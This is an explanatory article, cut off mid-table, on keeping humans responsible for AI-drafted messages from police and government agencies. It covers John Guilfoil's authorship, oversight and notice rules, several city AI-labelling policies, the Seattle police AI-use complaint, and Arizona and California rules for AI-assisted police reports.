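# Human oversight of AI-written public messages in police and government agencies

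## The three rules and the messages they govern

Human oversight of AI-written public messages means keeping a person in charge of what a police department or government agency tells residents when software has written some or all of the words. The software is usually a language model, which produces text by predicting likely continuations. ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude and Gemini all rest on such models, and agencies use them for press releases, social media posts, letters to residents and chatbot answers. In July 2025 John Guilfoil, in *Ensuring a human firewall*, proposed three rules for this work:

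- AI must never be the sole author of a message to constituents.
- An agency must never use AI to communicate with the public without human oversight.
- An agency must always tell constituents when it is using AI.

The names used for them below are the authorship rule, the oversight rule and the notice rule.

### The messages and the people behind them

The rules apply to constituent-facing communication, which is any message from a public agency to the people it serves, whether published to everyone or sent to one person. Examples include a police department's announcement of an arrest that names the suspect, a county's storm warning that tells people on low-lying streets to leave, a town hall's reply to a resident's complaint about a missed trash pickup, and a benefits agency's chatbot messages telling applicants which documents to bring.

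Different people are responsible for each of these messages. In a department large enough to have a public information officer (the employee who speaks for an agency to residents and the press), that officer typically writes the arrest release from the police reports, and a commander or the chief approves it. Emergency managers tend to write storm warnings, often from templates, because even a short delay matters. A clerk or caseworker answers the complaint, with or without a supervisor's signature. Staff or a vendor prepare the material the chatbot relies on, and someone approves its launch, but nobody writes its individual answers.

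Small agencies combine these jobs. Lee Spell is the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), Spell often does work that would otherwise go to a lawyer, a grant writer or a communications officer. Spell's ChatGPT history included 1,974 sessions in under three years. In an office like that, the writer and the approver (the person who must consent before a message goes out) may be the same person.

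### How a language model drafts, and why it errs fluently

A model starts from the text it is given, such as an instruction to write an arrest release and an officer's notes. It calculates how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats until the release is complete. Its training on a huge body of writing shaped those probabilities, so the draft looks like a press release, with the right headings and tone.

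Nothing in that loop compares the sentence with the arrest log. If the notes leave out the suspect's age, the model may supply one, because releases usually give an age after the name. The invented number will read as smoothly as the true details around it. Such an error is usually called a hallucination, a false statement or detail that a model presents as fact. Tools that look up documents before answering make these errors less common, though the model can still misread or embellish what it finds. Models are particularly weak on local detail. They "are not going to be experts in your government", the workforce researcher Gerald Young said in ICMA's *AI in Local Government*, an interview with the association of city and county managers. Young meant that they lack familiarity with local codes, policies and community context.

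Guilfoil describes the technology in a Statement of Principles that his firm, JGPR, offers for agencies to adopt. The statement covers hallucination in much the same terms. It also claims that artificial intelligence "does not exist" in language models, which is hard to defend given what models could do by late 2026. The rules depend only on the narrower point that a draft can be wrong without looking wrong.

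### Must, may and must never

Guilfoil wrote the article after the police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a drug-seizure photo that ChatGPT had altered. He sets out what an agency must do, may do and must never do with AI. It must label its use of AI, verify every claim, keep confidential information out of the software, train staff repeatedly and hold the human user responsible for all errors. Staff may use a model to write a first draft or analyze datasets, provided that an employee then edits and fact-checks the output. The forbidden uses include posting unreviewed text, letting residents mistake an AI for a person, and replacing human writing in police, fire and emergency medical incident reports.

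The two documents differ on emergencies. Guilfoil's Statement bars the software from speaking to 911 callers but lets a human call taker use it to find instructions or suggest a response. The article more broadly bans AI from "critical, real-time public safety interactions" and from being the face or voice of urgent public communication. An agency that adopted the Statement could clearly have a model draft a storm warning for a person to review, but under the article's wording it would have to argue that drafting counts as behind-the-scenes help.

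Guilfoil's rules are a professional's proposal that agencies are free to copy and amend. They bind nobody until an agency adopts them, unlike the statutes that require labels on some AI content. Guilfoil is a public information officer and the founder of JGPR, a Boston-based public relations firm that serves more than 500 police departments in 17 states. Because the firm sells the services of human communicators, it has a commercial interest in a rule that humans do the communicating, though that is no argument against the rules. JGPR says its own practice is stricter than the template. It says it uses AI for data analysis, proofreading and story ideas, and never as a "constituent-facing work product".

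### Four ways to divide the work

How hard the rules bite depends on how a person and a model share the job. Four arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | Authorship rule | Oversight rule | Notice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's text, polished by AI | Satisfied | Satisfied if the person rereads the new version | Applies, read literally |
| An AI draft that a person reviews | Depends on how much the person contributes | Depends on how good the review is | Applies |
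| AI text published unreviewed | Violated | Violated | Applies, but a label does not cure the other violations |
| A live system | Violated, read literally | Depends on whether supervising the system is enough | Applies |

Agencies commonly use AI to polish drafts. Seattle's police spokesperson, for instance, had a chatbot rewrite blog posts, according to PubliCola's *SPD’s Chief Spokesperson Asked AI for Help with Interview Prep* (2026). This raises no problem under the authorship rule, because a person supplied the facts. But a rewrite for tone can change substance. A model asked for tighter prose may well change "arrested on suspicion of burglary" to "arrested for burglary", so the person has to check the polished version against the original. The notice rule is awkward here because, read literally, it would require a label on a release even if software had only corrected the punctuation.

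With a reviewed draft, the model writes first and a person takes over. *Using AI Without Losing Authenticity*, from PIO Podcast, gives government communicators nearly the same rule as Guilfoil does, and compares the model to a junior employee who works fast but needs supervision. For these rules, human review means that a person checks the draft against its sources before release, rather than only for typos, and has the power to change or reject it.

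Text that goes out unreviewed breaks both the authorship and the oversight rule, and there is reason to think it happens. *Artificial Intelligence in the Workforce* (Young, 2025) surveyed 2,000 state and local government employees. In that survey, 28 percent said that staff where they work rarely or never review AI-generated content, while 42 percent said that staff review it always or most of the time. The question covered all AI content, including internal memos, so the share for public messages could be higher or lower. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that some public employees use output without reading it or adapting it to local context. A message that an approver only glances at before publishing is also effectively unreviewed, and residents can't tell this from the text.

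A live system is a chatbot or voice agent that answers the public without a person approving each answer. Guilfoil's scheme is inconsistent about these systems. One item forbids an agency to use the software to deliver communications directly to constituents, and calls for a person to do the final review of everything before publication. Another lets the agency offer a chatbot as a fast alternative to waiting for an employee, as long as people know what they are talking to. The two items are compatible only if "human oversight" can mean supervising the system (testing it, limiting its topics, reading samples of its answers) and if the authorship rule doesn't apply to live systems; otherwise, the scheme rules out the benefits chatbot.

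### How many public employees use AI

Transformer, citing Gallup, reports that more than 40 percent of US public-sector employees used AI at work in 2025. Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* gives the underlying numbers. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 43 percent used it at least a few times a year, up from 28 percent in mid-2024 and 17 percent in mid-2023. The private sector was about level, at 41 percent. Only 21 percent of public-sector employees used it several times a week or more. Growth has probably continued, since Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts use among all US employees at 53 percent in August 2026, but that figure does not separate out government.

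Other surveys put the share of government workers who use AI at between a quarter and nearly three-quarters, depending on the respondents and the definition of use. The Hoover Institution reported that one in four civil servants used generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) for work. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries, with Google as a sponsor; only 18 percent of them thought governments were using AI effectively. In Young's survey, from January 2025, 46 percent of state and local staff used AI tools at work. Use was lower in public safety, where 54 percent of staff never used them, but they made up only 8 percent of the sample and the figure is nearly two years old.

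For public messages, the kind of AI use matters more than the total. Writing was the most common application in Young's survey, with 25 percent of respondents saying their workplace used AI for it, while 17 percent reported customer service tools such as chatbots. A smaller, more recent survey of Wisconsin cities and villages showed a similar pattern. According to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026), 58 percent of the governments using AI used only internal tools, for tasks such as drafting emails, and 13 percent offered the public a chatbot or similar tool. Only 92 of 579 questionnaires were returned, so those percentages are rough.

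None of these surveys counted how many releases, posts or letters began as a model's draft. The best evidence comes from public records. A reporter who obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from Washington State officials found that the officials used it for social media posts and replies to constituents' emails, as described in Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*. Such logs prove that the practice exists but can't establish how common it is.

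### The case for using it

Most agencies put speed first. In Pennsylvania, 175 state employees trained to use ChatGPT estimated that they saved an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it, according to Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*. That figure covers research and summarizing as well as drafting. Among US workers generally, frequent AI users also say they spend less time writing, according to Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

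Editor and Publisher's *New Ragan and Page research exposes AI's hidden "verification tax"* (2026) summarizes research on professional communicators, which found that the time people spend fact-checking AI output frequently offsets the time it saves. Agencies under the oversight rule have to do this checking. If a draft saves thirty minutes and a proper check takes twenty, the net saving is ten minutes, but an officer who skips the check still saves thirty. Estimates of time saved therefore mean little unless we know whether officers checked the drafts properly.

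Plain language and translation could also help an agency reach people it now serves badly. A model can turn a page of eligibility rules into something an applicant can follow, or translate a storm warning into Vietnamese at two in the morning. In Young's survey, 62 percent of the employees to whom the question applied said AI had made translation and language assistance more effective. A survey of staff can't show whether residents understood the results. An approver who doesn't read Vietnamese can't check the warning, so the agency has to find someone who does or send it unchecked.

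Staffing is another constraint. As of 2018, 93 percent of the nearly 18,000 state and local police agencies in the United States had fewer than 100 sworn officers, according to the National Policing Institute. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports that nearly 90 percent of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have under 10,000 residents. Many small agencies and towns have no full-time communicator, and without an AI draft they may send a message late or not at all. The same shortage also leaves them less time to review the draft.

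### The case for restraint

People act on official messages. A resident who reads on a police page that a neighbor faces a felony charge will tend to believe it, and a correction may never reach them. If an evacuation notice names the wrong street, someone in danger may stay home. Once an agency posts a model's draft, the draft carries the agency's authority, regardless of how much care went into it. These risks give weight to Guilfoil's remark that public safety is not something an agency can "beta test".

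According to Reboot Democracy, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, who had no training in AI used ChatGPT to help write a report to the Children's Court. The worker gave the chatbot confidential details about the family and missed that its text played down signs of danger. The three rules do not cover this report because it went to a court and not to the public, but the same error could easily occur in a public message. A reader could easily miss it because the text had the wrong emphasis, not an obvious false fact. In Young's survey, 38 percent of employees said their employer had trained them to use AI.

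Guilfoil puts most weight on trust. He argues that an agency loses it as soon as a taxpayer feels misled about who or what is talking to them. He offers no data, only the familiar annoyance of reaching a chatbot instead of an airline representative. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports more mixed survey evidence. On average across its member countries, 43 percent of people were confident that government use of AI would bring services better tailored to their needs, but only 37 percent were confident that humans would keep oversight of critical decisions, and 34 percent that governments would be open about where they use AI. Another question offered six good outcomes, and 35 percent of people expected none of them. The survey covered government AI in general, including benefit decisions and policing, so the results don't measure how people would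 react to a press release written with AI's help.

Public employees think their residents are more satisfied than that. In Young's survey, which covered employees but not residents, 65 percent of those with a basis for an answer said their community was satisfied with AI-enabled services, and 9 percent said it was dissatisfied.

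## Deciding which messages and which uses of AI are covered

To follow Guilfoil's notice rule, an agency first has to decide what counts as using AI. KNKX (2026) reported from Seattle that most local governments license Microsoft 365, which includes the Copilot chatbot at no extra cost. A clerk therefore gets a spell checker and a chatbot that can write whole letters in the same package. Nearly every message would need a label if every correction counted, but almost none would if only text written entirely by AI counted, because a person can change a few words before posting.

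A policy needs a threshold, the point at which its duties begin. "Substantive use" means AI use above that threshold, which each agency sets differently. Different duties can begin at different points. Seattle, San Francisco and San José all tell staff to review whatever a generative tool produces, however little of it they keep. They differ on labeling, and most problems with thresholds involve labels.

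An agency can decide which messages its policy covers by audience (residents or colleagues), by tool (a chatbot or a spell checker) or by how much the AI contributed. If a police spokesperson asks Copilot to shorten a notice about a parade, a policy covering all messages to residents or all uses of generative AI would apply. A policy based on the AI's contribution might not, because Copilot only cut text.

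### Where six policies draw the line

The policy that the City of Seattle adopted in 2023 requires staff to credit an AI system if its text is "used substantively in a final product". AI-generated images and videos always need a credit. The policy doesn't define "substantively" but tells each department to set its own threshold, in line with the policy's principles and intellectual property law. Intellectual property law is little help here because it deals with ownership, while residents want to know who is communicating with them.

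Seattle adopted a broader AI policy in September 2025, but its rule for text is identical to the old one, according to Barnett's *Police Department Acknowledges Using AI*. The city's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* page still presented the 2025 policy as current in June 2026.

The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) sort uses into risk tiers, starting with the audience. Staff who draft internal emails and memos with an approved tool don't have to disclose it. "Drafting or translating public-facing content" is in a higher tier. For these uses, staff must record the tool in a city inventory and notify the people affected if AI "substantially contributed to the work product". This settles many everyday cases quickly, but the guidelines don't define "substantially", so staff face the same difficulty as in Seattle with every press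 release.

Other passages in the guidelines set a lower threshold for disclosure. The summary on the first page calls for disclosure whenever AI "contributes to" public-facing work, and a later passage tells staff to cite any AI content they paraphrase, quote or incorporate. An employee who had Copilot rewrite two sentences of a release could find support both for labelling it and for not labelling it. The guidelines also put translating public content in the higher tier, but "improving language access" between residents and staff in the lowest. Perhaps the city meant to separate published text from conversation at a counter, but the guidelines don't explain the difference.

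Text also moves between San Francisco's tiers, which have no rule for this. A sergeant might use AI to summarize an incident for colleagues, with no duty to disclose it, and the public information officer might then paste two paragraphs of the summary into a release. The information officer has used no AI and may not know that the sergeant did.

The city's police follow a simpler rule. The San Francisco Police Department's *Interim Department Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2025), issued as Department Notice 25-064, requires members to "always disclose usage of Generative AI in your output". It sets no minimum amount of AI use, makes no exception for internal work, and doesn't specify the disclosure's wording or placement. The quoted sentence is copied word for word from an earlier edition of the City and County of San Francisco guidelines. The department published its notice on June 23,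 2025, two weeks before the city issued its tiers, which suggests that nobody planned the difference between the two rules. Since the notice runs until June 2028, a police spokesperson may work under a stricter rule than a parks department spokesperson for three years.

New York City has guidance similar to the police notice. Version 2.0 of the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *NYC Use Guidance*, dated December 30, 2025, tells staff to disclose when content is "generated or assisted by GenAI". One of its examples of good practice is a newsletter with a note that AI produced the first drafts and city staff made the final edits. The guidance sets no minimum for "assisted", although it defines generative AI as AI whose primary function is to generate content, which should exclude an ordinary spell checker. The disclosure line is also advice, since it appears under the heading "What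 you should do", whereas the cybersecurity section has "What you must do".

The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) base the citation requirement for text on the finished version. Text needs a citation if AI generated all of it, as with most machine translations, transcripts and chatbot answers, or if its tone "reads more like Generative AI" than like the city. The tone test will typically not apply once staff have edited the text, "as it should be". Images and videos need a citation in every frame, even after heavy editing.

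San José's test is the narrowest of the tests for text, and it depends on style. If a model invents a suspect's age in a press release and an editor then removes the stiff phrasing, the release no longer sounds like AI and needs no citation, but the age is still wrong. The city's examples don't follow the test consistently, either. In one, an employee edits and fact-checks a ChatGPT email to software developers and still adds a line crediting ChatGPT.

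Boston revised its policy in March 2026, the latest date among the six policies. The revision clarified which tools staff may use and how much discretion department heads have. The policy regulates tools and tasks but sets no threshold for labelling, so it does not by itself tell a spokesperson whether to disclose AI use to residents. Employees may not use tools missing from the city's inventory or generate misleading content, and they need the consent of the city's language access team before they translate vital documents with AI. For common tasks, the city refers employees to separate Use Case Guidelines, which it encourages them to follow.

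Most of these tests depend on how someone produced a text, which readers can't see. Only the writer, or someone with a saved log, can establish whether AI "assisted" with a newsletter. A resident can apply San José's test for tone by reading the post, but learns little from it about where the facts came from.

### The Seattle police posts

The Seattle Police Department's dispute over its own posts shows how a vague threshold works in a contested case. It began in August 2024, when a sergeant complained that another sergeant was using AI for emails and internal reports. The Office of Police Accountability, the city body that investigates complaints about police employees, took up the case. The accused sergeant, who has dyslexia, told investigators about routinely writing a draft without names or other sensitive details, pasting it into ChatGPT to fix the grammar and tone, editing the result,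 and then adding the details by hand.

In *Closed Case Summary*, Glenn (2025), the office's interim director, found no violation. Glenn reasoned that the sergeant's use of ChatGPT was unlikely to count as "substantive use" because the sergeant was the original author and had reviewed the output. On this reading, the most important factor is who wrote the original text rather than how much ChatGPT changed it, which the summary doesn't measure.

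The office also couldn't check the routine independently. City technicians scanned eight computers and had trouble connecting to three others. The scans found no visits to AI websites, although the sergeant had admitted using AI on department computers. The office relied largely on the sergeant's account, which the witnesses didn't contradict.

The department had no AI rules of its own, and its manual didn't mention the city's. According to Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy*, that left officers to work out whether the city policy applied to them. In April 2025 the Seattle Office of Police Accountability (2025) recommended that the department write a policy and consider adopting the city's. Police chief Barnes (2025) replied in July that a work group was "in its infancy" and listed the recommendation as "in development".

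An anonymous complaint in 2025 alleged that the department had used generative AI to write several public statements without attribution, including an April statement from Barnes about a violent crime plan, a July post about his confirmation as chief and an August post about recent shootings. Barnett ran the three through AI detectors, which flagged all or much of the text as AI-written, though such tools make mistakes. None of the department's communications carried an AI label.

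The department's spokesperson answered that the department "has not used generative AI in any substantive way" in its communications. Staff had tried it to clarify existing text, find plainer language and brainstorm, always with a person involved, and never as "a primary author". Similar reasoning had cleared the sergeant. The department's lawyer, Becca Boatright, went further and argued that tools that fix grammar, offer "suggested wording changes" or shorten text are not generative AI under the policy.

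Boatright's argument is sensible for an ordinary spell checker but much weaker for ChatGPT, because an employee can use the same tool to fix a comma or write the whole post. If the policy exempts all rewording, a spokesperson can paste in three rough notes, ask for better wording and publish the result. The city's technology staff do treat writing aids as AI. The Seattle Information Technology Department's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Report* (2026) lists Grammarly, Textio and Jasper as communication tools in its survey of AI software. The policy can cover such tools without requiring a label for every use, such as correcting a comma.

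The Office of Police Accountability referred the complaint back to the department as a "supervisor action", its category for minor violations and performance problems that coaching can fix. Barnett noted that the supervisor would probably be Barbara DeLollis, the department's communications director, whose office was the subject of the complaint. A department spokesperson later told PubliCola that the oversight office had determined that using AI tools "in this way without appropriate acknowledgement" violated city policy "at that time".

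That finding is hard to reconcile with the sergeant's case. The department described the uses as editing, interview preparation and blog strategy. The sergeant had also used AI for editing, and interview preparation doesn't normally end in a "final product" that anyone could label. The communications staff were writing for the public, which may explain the stricter result, but the attribution rule doesn't mention audience. The words "at that time" suggest that the rule has since changed, but the rule for text had not.

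PubliCola had also asked for records of all generative AI use by the chief, the chief's staff and the communications staff in the first nine months of 2025. The department released seven documents, all from DeLollis, and confirmed that they covered the whole communications team and that Barnes had never used generative AI. PubliCola reported on them in June 2026. In one, DeLollis had asked ChatGPT to rewrite a published post about a nuisance motel. The other six came from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, and dealt with interview coaching, the goals of the police blog, ideas for on-camera work and the end of the department's federal consent decree, a court-supervised reform agreement.

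The city's technology department confirmed that it had approved neither tool for employees. In 2025 its spokesperson had told Barnett that the police were authorized to use "specific" generative AI applications, but had not named them. Its 2026 report lists C3, Amazon Q and Claude as assistants that the police tested.

Two of the seven documents came without the prompts used to produce them. Both were guides to communicating about the consent decree, and one contained sample opinion-page language and social media posts ready to publish. Without the prompts, an outsider can't tell whether DeLollis supplied the facts and asked for polish or asked the AI for everything, so the department alone decides whether the use met the "substantive" threshold. The missing prompts also cast doubt on the department's assurance that the seven documents were complete.

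As PubliCola describes them, none of the seven is a draft of the three posts that Barnett tested. Either AI didn't write those posts or the department didn't produce the records, so the case doesn't prove that Seattle's police published AI-written statements. But it shows that the department could deny substantive use of AI without ever defining what that meant.

Mayor Katie Wilson has since given all city employees access to Copilot Chat and announced a block on generally available AI tools that the city has not reviewed and approved (City of Seattle, *Seattle’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision*, letter of May 4, 2026). Chat logs that KNKX obtained showed Seattle employees outside the police using ChatGPT without authorization for emails, presentations and grant applications.

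The block covers city devices but not personal ones, and PubliCola could not establish whether DeLollis had used a city computer or a personal one. The block also does not change the threshold for labeling a release. A spokesperson can now draft an entire release in an approved tool, and whether it needs a label still depends on how "substantively" is interpreted. The police department now says it does not condone using generative AI "to write narratives or communications", but does not specify whether rewording counts as writing.

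### Six messages under three policies

The table shows whether each policy calls for a label on six hypothetical messages, five published by a police spokesperson and one produced by the department's website chatbot. The spell checker in the table only flags errors, and the other tools are generative AI. Several entries are judgments because the policies don't settle them.

| Message | City of Seattle | San Francisco Police Department | City of San José |
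|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checked post | No | No | No |
| Paragraph that AI reworded | Unclear: the two Seattle cases point in opposite directions | Yes | Only if it sounds like AI |
| AI first draft, later edited | Probably, but the department sets the threshold | Yes | Usually no |
| Machine translation | Probably, though a person wrote the original | Yes | Yes |
| AI-enhanced photo | Unclear: the rule covers images that AI "created" | Yes | Probably, on the image itself |
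| Chatbot answer | Yes | Probably, though the notice addresses members' own output | Yes |

The policies fully agree only on the spell-checked post and nearly agree on the chatbot answer. Most AI-assisted public messages fall between those two cases, and San Francisco and San José have different rules for them.

The edited first draft is the most important row because a model is most likely to have supplied facts there. San Francisco's police must label such a draft, while San José's police usually don't have to. In Seattle, labeling depends on how much of the AI text survives and on a threshold that the department hadn't written down. Under New York's guidance the draft would need a note, as in the newsletter example. San Francisco's civilian departments would have to decide whether the AI's contribution was substantial. San Francisco did label its own guidelines, which end with a note that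 ChatGPT helped draft them and that staff reviewed and finalized the content.

Under Glenn's reading, an AI translation into Vietnamese might not need a label, because a person wrote the English original, just as the Seattle sergeant wrote the first draft. Yet AI produced every word that a Vietnamese-speaking resident reads. San José's rule handles this better because it explicitly includes translations. Boston controls the same risk earlier, by requiring consent before anyone translates a vital document with AI.

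The word "enhanced" is hard to apply to photos. Software that brightens a picture leaves the objects in it unchanged, but a generative tool asked to sharpen the same picture may redraw them. The altered Westbrook photo is an example. Seattle's rule clearly covers images generated entirely by AI, but it is much less clear about real photos that AI partly redrew. San Francisco's city guidelines might forbid the Westbrook photo even with a label, because they ban AI content that someone could mistake for real.

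### Broad and narrow thresholds

A broad threshold is easy to follow. Staff under the San Francisco police notice disclose any use of generative AI, so they needn't estimate percentages or guess what a later investigator will call substantive. The rule is also easier to enforce, because one chat log showing any use can prove that an unlabelled post broke it.

If every use of AI requires a label, residents learn little from seeing one. The same notice would appear on a post whose second sentence Copilot shortened and on a post that Copilot made up from a one-line request. As AI moves into ordinary office software, nearly everything an agency publishes could end up with a label, so the label would no longer set any message apart. Staff who find the rule silly may also stop following it, and an agency that tolerates this in small cases will find it harder to enforce the rule in a serious one.

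A narrow threshold limits the label to messages where it would be informative. But the threshold is easy to evade, often without dishonesty. A San José employee can escape the test for tone by editing the draft, which the city wants anyway. In Seattle, the writer could say that a person had the idea first, or that the tool only suggested wording. Those who decide whether a use was substantive are usually the ones who would have to add the label, and they have an incentive to remember their own contribution as the larger one.

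Narrow tests also tend to measure the amount of AI text, which is a poor guide to risk. If a model drops "on suspicion of" from an arrest release, that small change can seriously harm the person named, whereas four paragraphs of AI-written advice about locking car doors can do little damage.

Because of cases like the arrest release, agencies should review every message written or edited with AI, even if the AI only lightly reworded it. The case for a limit is stronger for labels, and the most useful limit would depend on what the AI supplied. The agency would label a message if the AI supplied facts, most of the wording, a translation or any part of an image, but not if it only corrected spelling or trimmed sentences that a person then checked. Where a statute requires a label, the statute's definition applies instead of the agency's.

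People will still argue about what "most of the wording" means under such a rule. Worked examples would narrow those arguments with less effort than a longer definition, and New York's newsletter is a good model. A police department could classify the six messages above in an afternoon and put the list in its manual. Seattle's 2023 city policy called for roughly that when it directed departments to set their own thresholds. Two years later, the police department was defending its posts under a standard it had never written, which its spokesperson and lawyer interpreted only after the complaint arrived. Someone outside the communications office should settle the examples before any particular post is in dispute.

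## Naming a person who is responsible for the message

Seattle's police defended their posts partly by denying that AI had ever been "a primary author". Guilfoil's authorship rule also depends on the word "author", which is vague. It can mean whoever chose the words or whoever knew the facts, and readers of an official letter usually treat the signer as its author even if an assistant wrote it. Once a model chooses the words, an agency has to decide what a person must still do to count as an author. It also needs a responsible author, a named employee who is accountable for the message whatever tool drafted it.

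### What "never the sole author" can mean

On the weakest reading of the rule, AI is not the sole author if a person pressed send, so the rule forbids only messages that software publishes by itself. In spring 2025 Cassie Franklin, the mayor of Everett, Washington, sent a member of Congress a signed letter supporting a bill to help cities buy police drones. ChatGPT wrote all of it from a staff member's three-sentence prompt, according to Cascade PBS and KNKX, the public broadcasters that obtained the city's chat logs. Franklin couldn't remember whether staff had told her this, but she was comfortable with them using AI. A letter to residents about trash fees could be written and sent the same way.

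A stricter interpretation requires a person to read the text. Kim Lund, the mayor of Bellingham, Washington, told the same reporters that she reads AI drafts "top to bottom" and probably changes a word or two to keep them in her voice. A reader can catch a wrong tone or a promise the mayor doesn't want to make, but won't catch a plausible false statement without already knowing it is false. An Everett employee asked ChatGPT for the main themes in public comments on the city's growth plan. It grouped 29 comments and reported "significant concerns" about the pace of development. The employee had looked over the comments and found that they supported more housing. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to doubt it.

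Editing an AI-written message can mean changing very little. In February 2025 a Bellingham resident complained to the city about unplowed streets. A staff member pasted the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a reply that acknowledged the concerns but said crews had been out plowing. Range Media's *Washington cities’ AI policies play catch-up as officials embrace new tech* reports that the city added four words to the result and sent it. In the reply, the city told the resident that crews had made multiple trips to her street. In the quoted instruction, the staff member mentioned only that crews were out. We can't tell from the four-word edit whether the staff member supplied the detail about her street some other way or the model made it up.

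Under the strongest reading of responsibility, a person must supply the facts and the judgment and be able to defend each sentence. If a reporter asks how the department knows that a suspect fled on foot, the author can name the report or the detective. A Seattle sergeant came close to meeting this standard by writing a draft, having ChatGPT fix the grammar and then adding the sensitive details by hand. The standard doesn't depend much on who typed the words, so it suits public information officers, who have always passed on facts that other people gathered. But a spokesperson would fail it if they prompted an AI for a release, liked the result and couldn't say where the third paragraph came from.

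Agencies should adopt this reading. Its main weakness is that an outsider can't tell whether the author met it, and that problem came before a court in Arizona in November 2026.

### The stricter rules for police reports

An Arizona state trooper arrested a driver on October 29, 2026, and wrote the report with Truleo, an AI drafting tool. The report ended with a note that AI had assisted and that the content reflected "the officer's own observations and recollections". This disclaimer claimed nearly the strongest form of authorship for the officer. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County Superior Court released the driver anyway. Fenzel said the court could not weigh whether AI had authored the factual allegations, in whole or in part, and so could not determine probable cause at that time. The prosecution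 can still go ahead.

A lawyer for the state police answered that the trooper "remains the author of the report". Department policy requires troopers to check the draft against body-camera footage, verify the times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors. A supervisor then reviews the report. If the trooper followed this policy, the report may have been sound. But the disclaimer gave the court only the conclusion, without showing which parts came from Truleo or how the trooper had checked them.

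The county's prosecutors tried to help by writing a better disclaimer. Grigg (2026) reported on their November 10 email to police agencies in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, and Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) describes its contents. The prosecutors conceded that they didn't know exactly what judges expected. They proposed a statement in which officers say that they used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for tasks such as grammar and organization, that all the facts came from their own investigation, and that they retain full responsibility.

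That wording fits some uses of AI much better than others. Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, generates a whole narrative from body-camera audio. An officer who starts with this draft would struggle to call the tool an administrative aid, because the software first selected what to include. A template also makes it easy for every officer to sign the same sentence, whatever they did.

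Police in Gilbert, Arizona, used Draft One for a report on a November 12 arrest. Fenzel gave the narrative limited weight because it included so little information about AI's contribution. He also found no probable cause for the felony charge, but that was because the facts left unclear whether the alleged victim had reason to fear imminent injury. Focal News presents the prosecutors' email as a response to both rulings, but the email was sent two days before the Gilbert arrest, so it can't have been a response to that ruling. Both rulings came from one judicial officer, so it is too early to say what Arizona courts in general will demand.

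In 2025, California enacted Penal Code section 13663, which requires an officer who prepares a report with AI to sign it. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, the signature verifies that the officer has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. This makes the officer responsible for the report's accuracy as well as for reviewing it.

The statute doesn't require the officer to write first, however. Its definitions, reproduced in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663*, describe a "first draft" as a document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence", so a model may write the whole draft. The officer becomes answerable by verifying the final version. The AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement, and the software must log who used AI and who made changes, according to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping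 Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*. The digital rights group EFF, which supported the bill, says departments must keep the first draft so that judges and defense lawyers can see which portions the officer wrote, a comparison the Arizona court didn't have.

Departments can be stricter than the statute. San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a December 2025 order, authorized no generative AI program to write a police report. A later order on the same procedure, San Diego Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026), warns members that responses from models such as ChatGPT "are not always accurate". El Segundo Police Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Police Reports* (2026) restates officers' statutory duties and refers to professional standards that "prohibit or strictly limit" AI content in official documentation.

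### Which of these duties suit public messages

Section 13663 covers official reports that an officer signs, but not ordinary press releases or Facebook posts. The difference makes some sense because a report can help put someone in jail. But a judge may examine an arrest report before much depends on it, and a defense lawyer can challenge it. A post naming the same suspect gets no such scrutiny, and thousands of people may read it within the hour.

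The duty to verify the facts carries over most easily. Before a release goes out, the responsible author could sign a line in the file confirming that the facts are true and naming the records that support them. Arizona's checklist of times, names, locations and actions would work almost unchanged for an arrest release, and a storm warning needs a similar checklist for streets, shelters and hours. Training before anyone uses the tool makes sense for both kinds of writing.

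Supervisor review should depend on the stakes. Requiring it for every parade notice would use up the time AI was supposed to save. A second person should review a message if it names a suspect, tells people to leave their homes, or states a fee, a deadline or a legal right, because a reader may act on it before any correction arrives.

A police report records what the officer saw, but a spokesperson usually didn't see the events, so the equivalent duty is to know who did and to have asked them. Public messages also don't need a sworn statement printed at the bottom. The agency can keep the responsible person's name in its records, though according to Range Media, Washington's interim guidelines for state employees call for AI-generated content to disclose the human reviewer's name, the model and the exact prompt. State guidance on labeling published documents doesn't appear to be widely followed.

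### Who answers for what

Four people can contribute to a message. The drafter writes it or prompts the model. The subject expert, such as a detective for an arrest or a water superintendent for a fee, knows whether it is true. The approver authorizes its release. The agency head decides which tools staff may use and how many people do the work. Police policies assign responsibility to only some of these people.

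Many departments start from a template. One is *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2024) by Lexipol, a company that supplies policy manuals to police agencies. Milwaukee Police Department's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats much of its wording. Sacramento Police Department's *Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2025) adds a supervisor. The Future Policing Institute wrote another model policy, revised in April 2024. San Diego's civilian oversight body, the Commission on Police Practices, attached that policy to its *Policy Standing Committee Agenda* (2025).

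| Policy | Person who uses the AI | Supervisor | Agency head |
|---|---|---|---|
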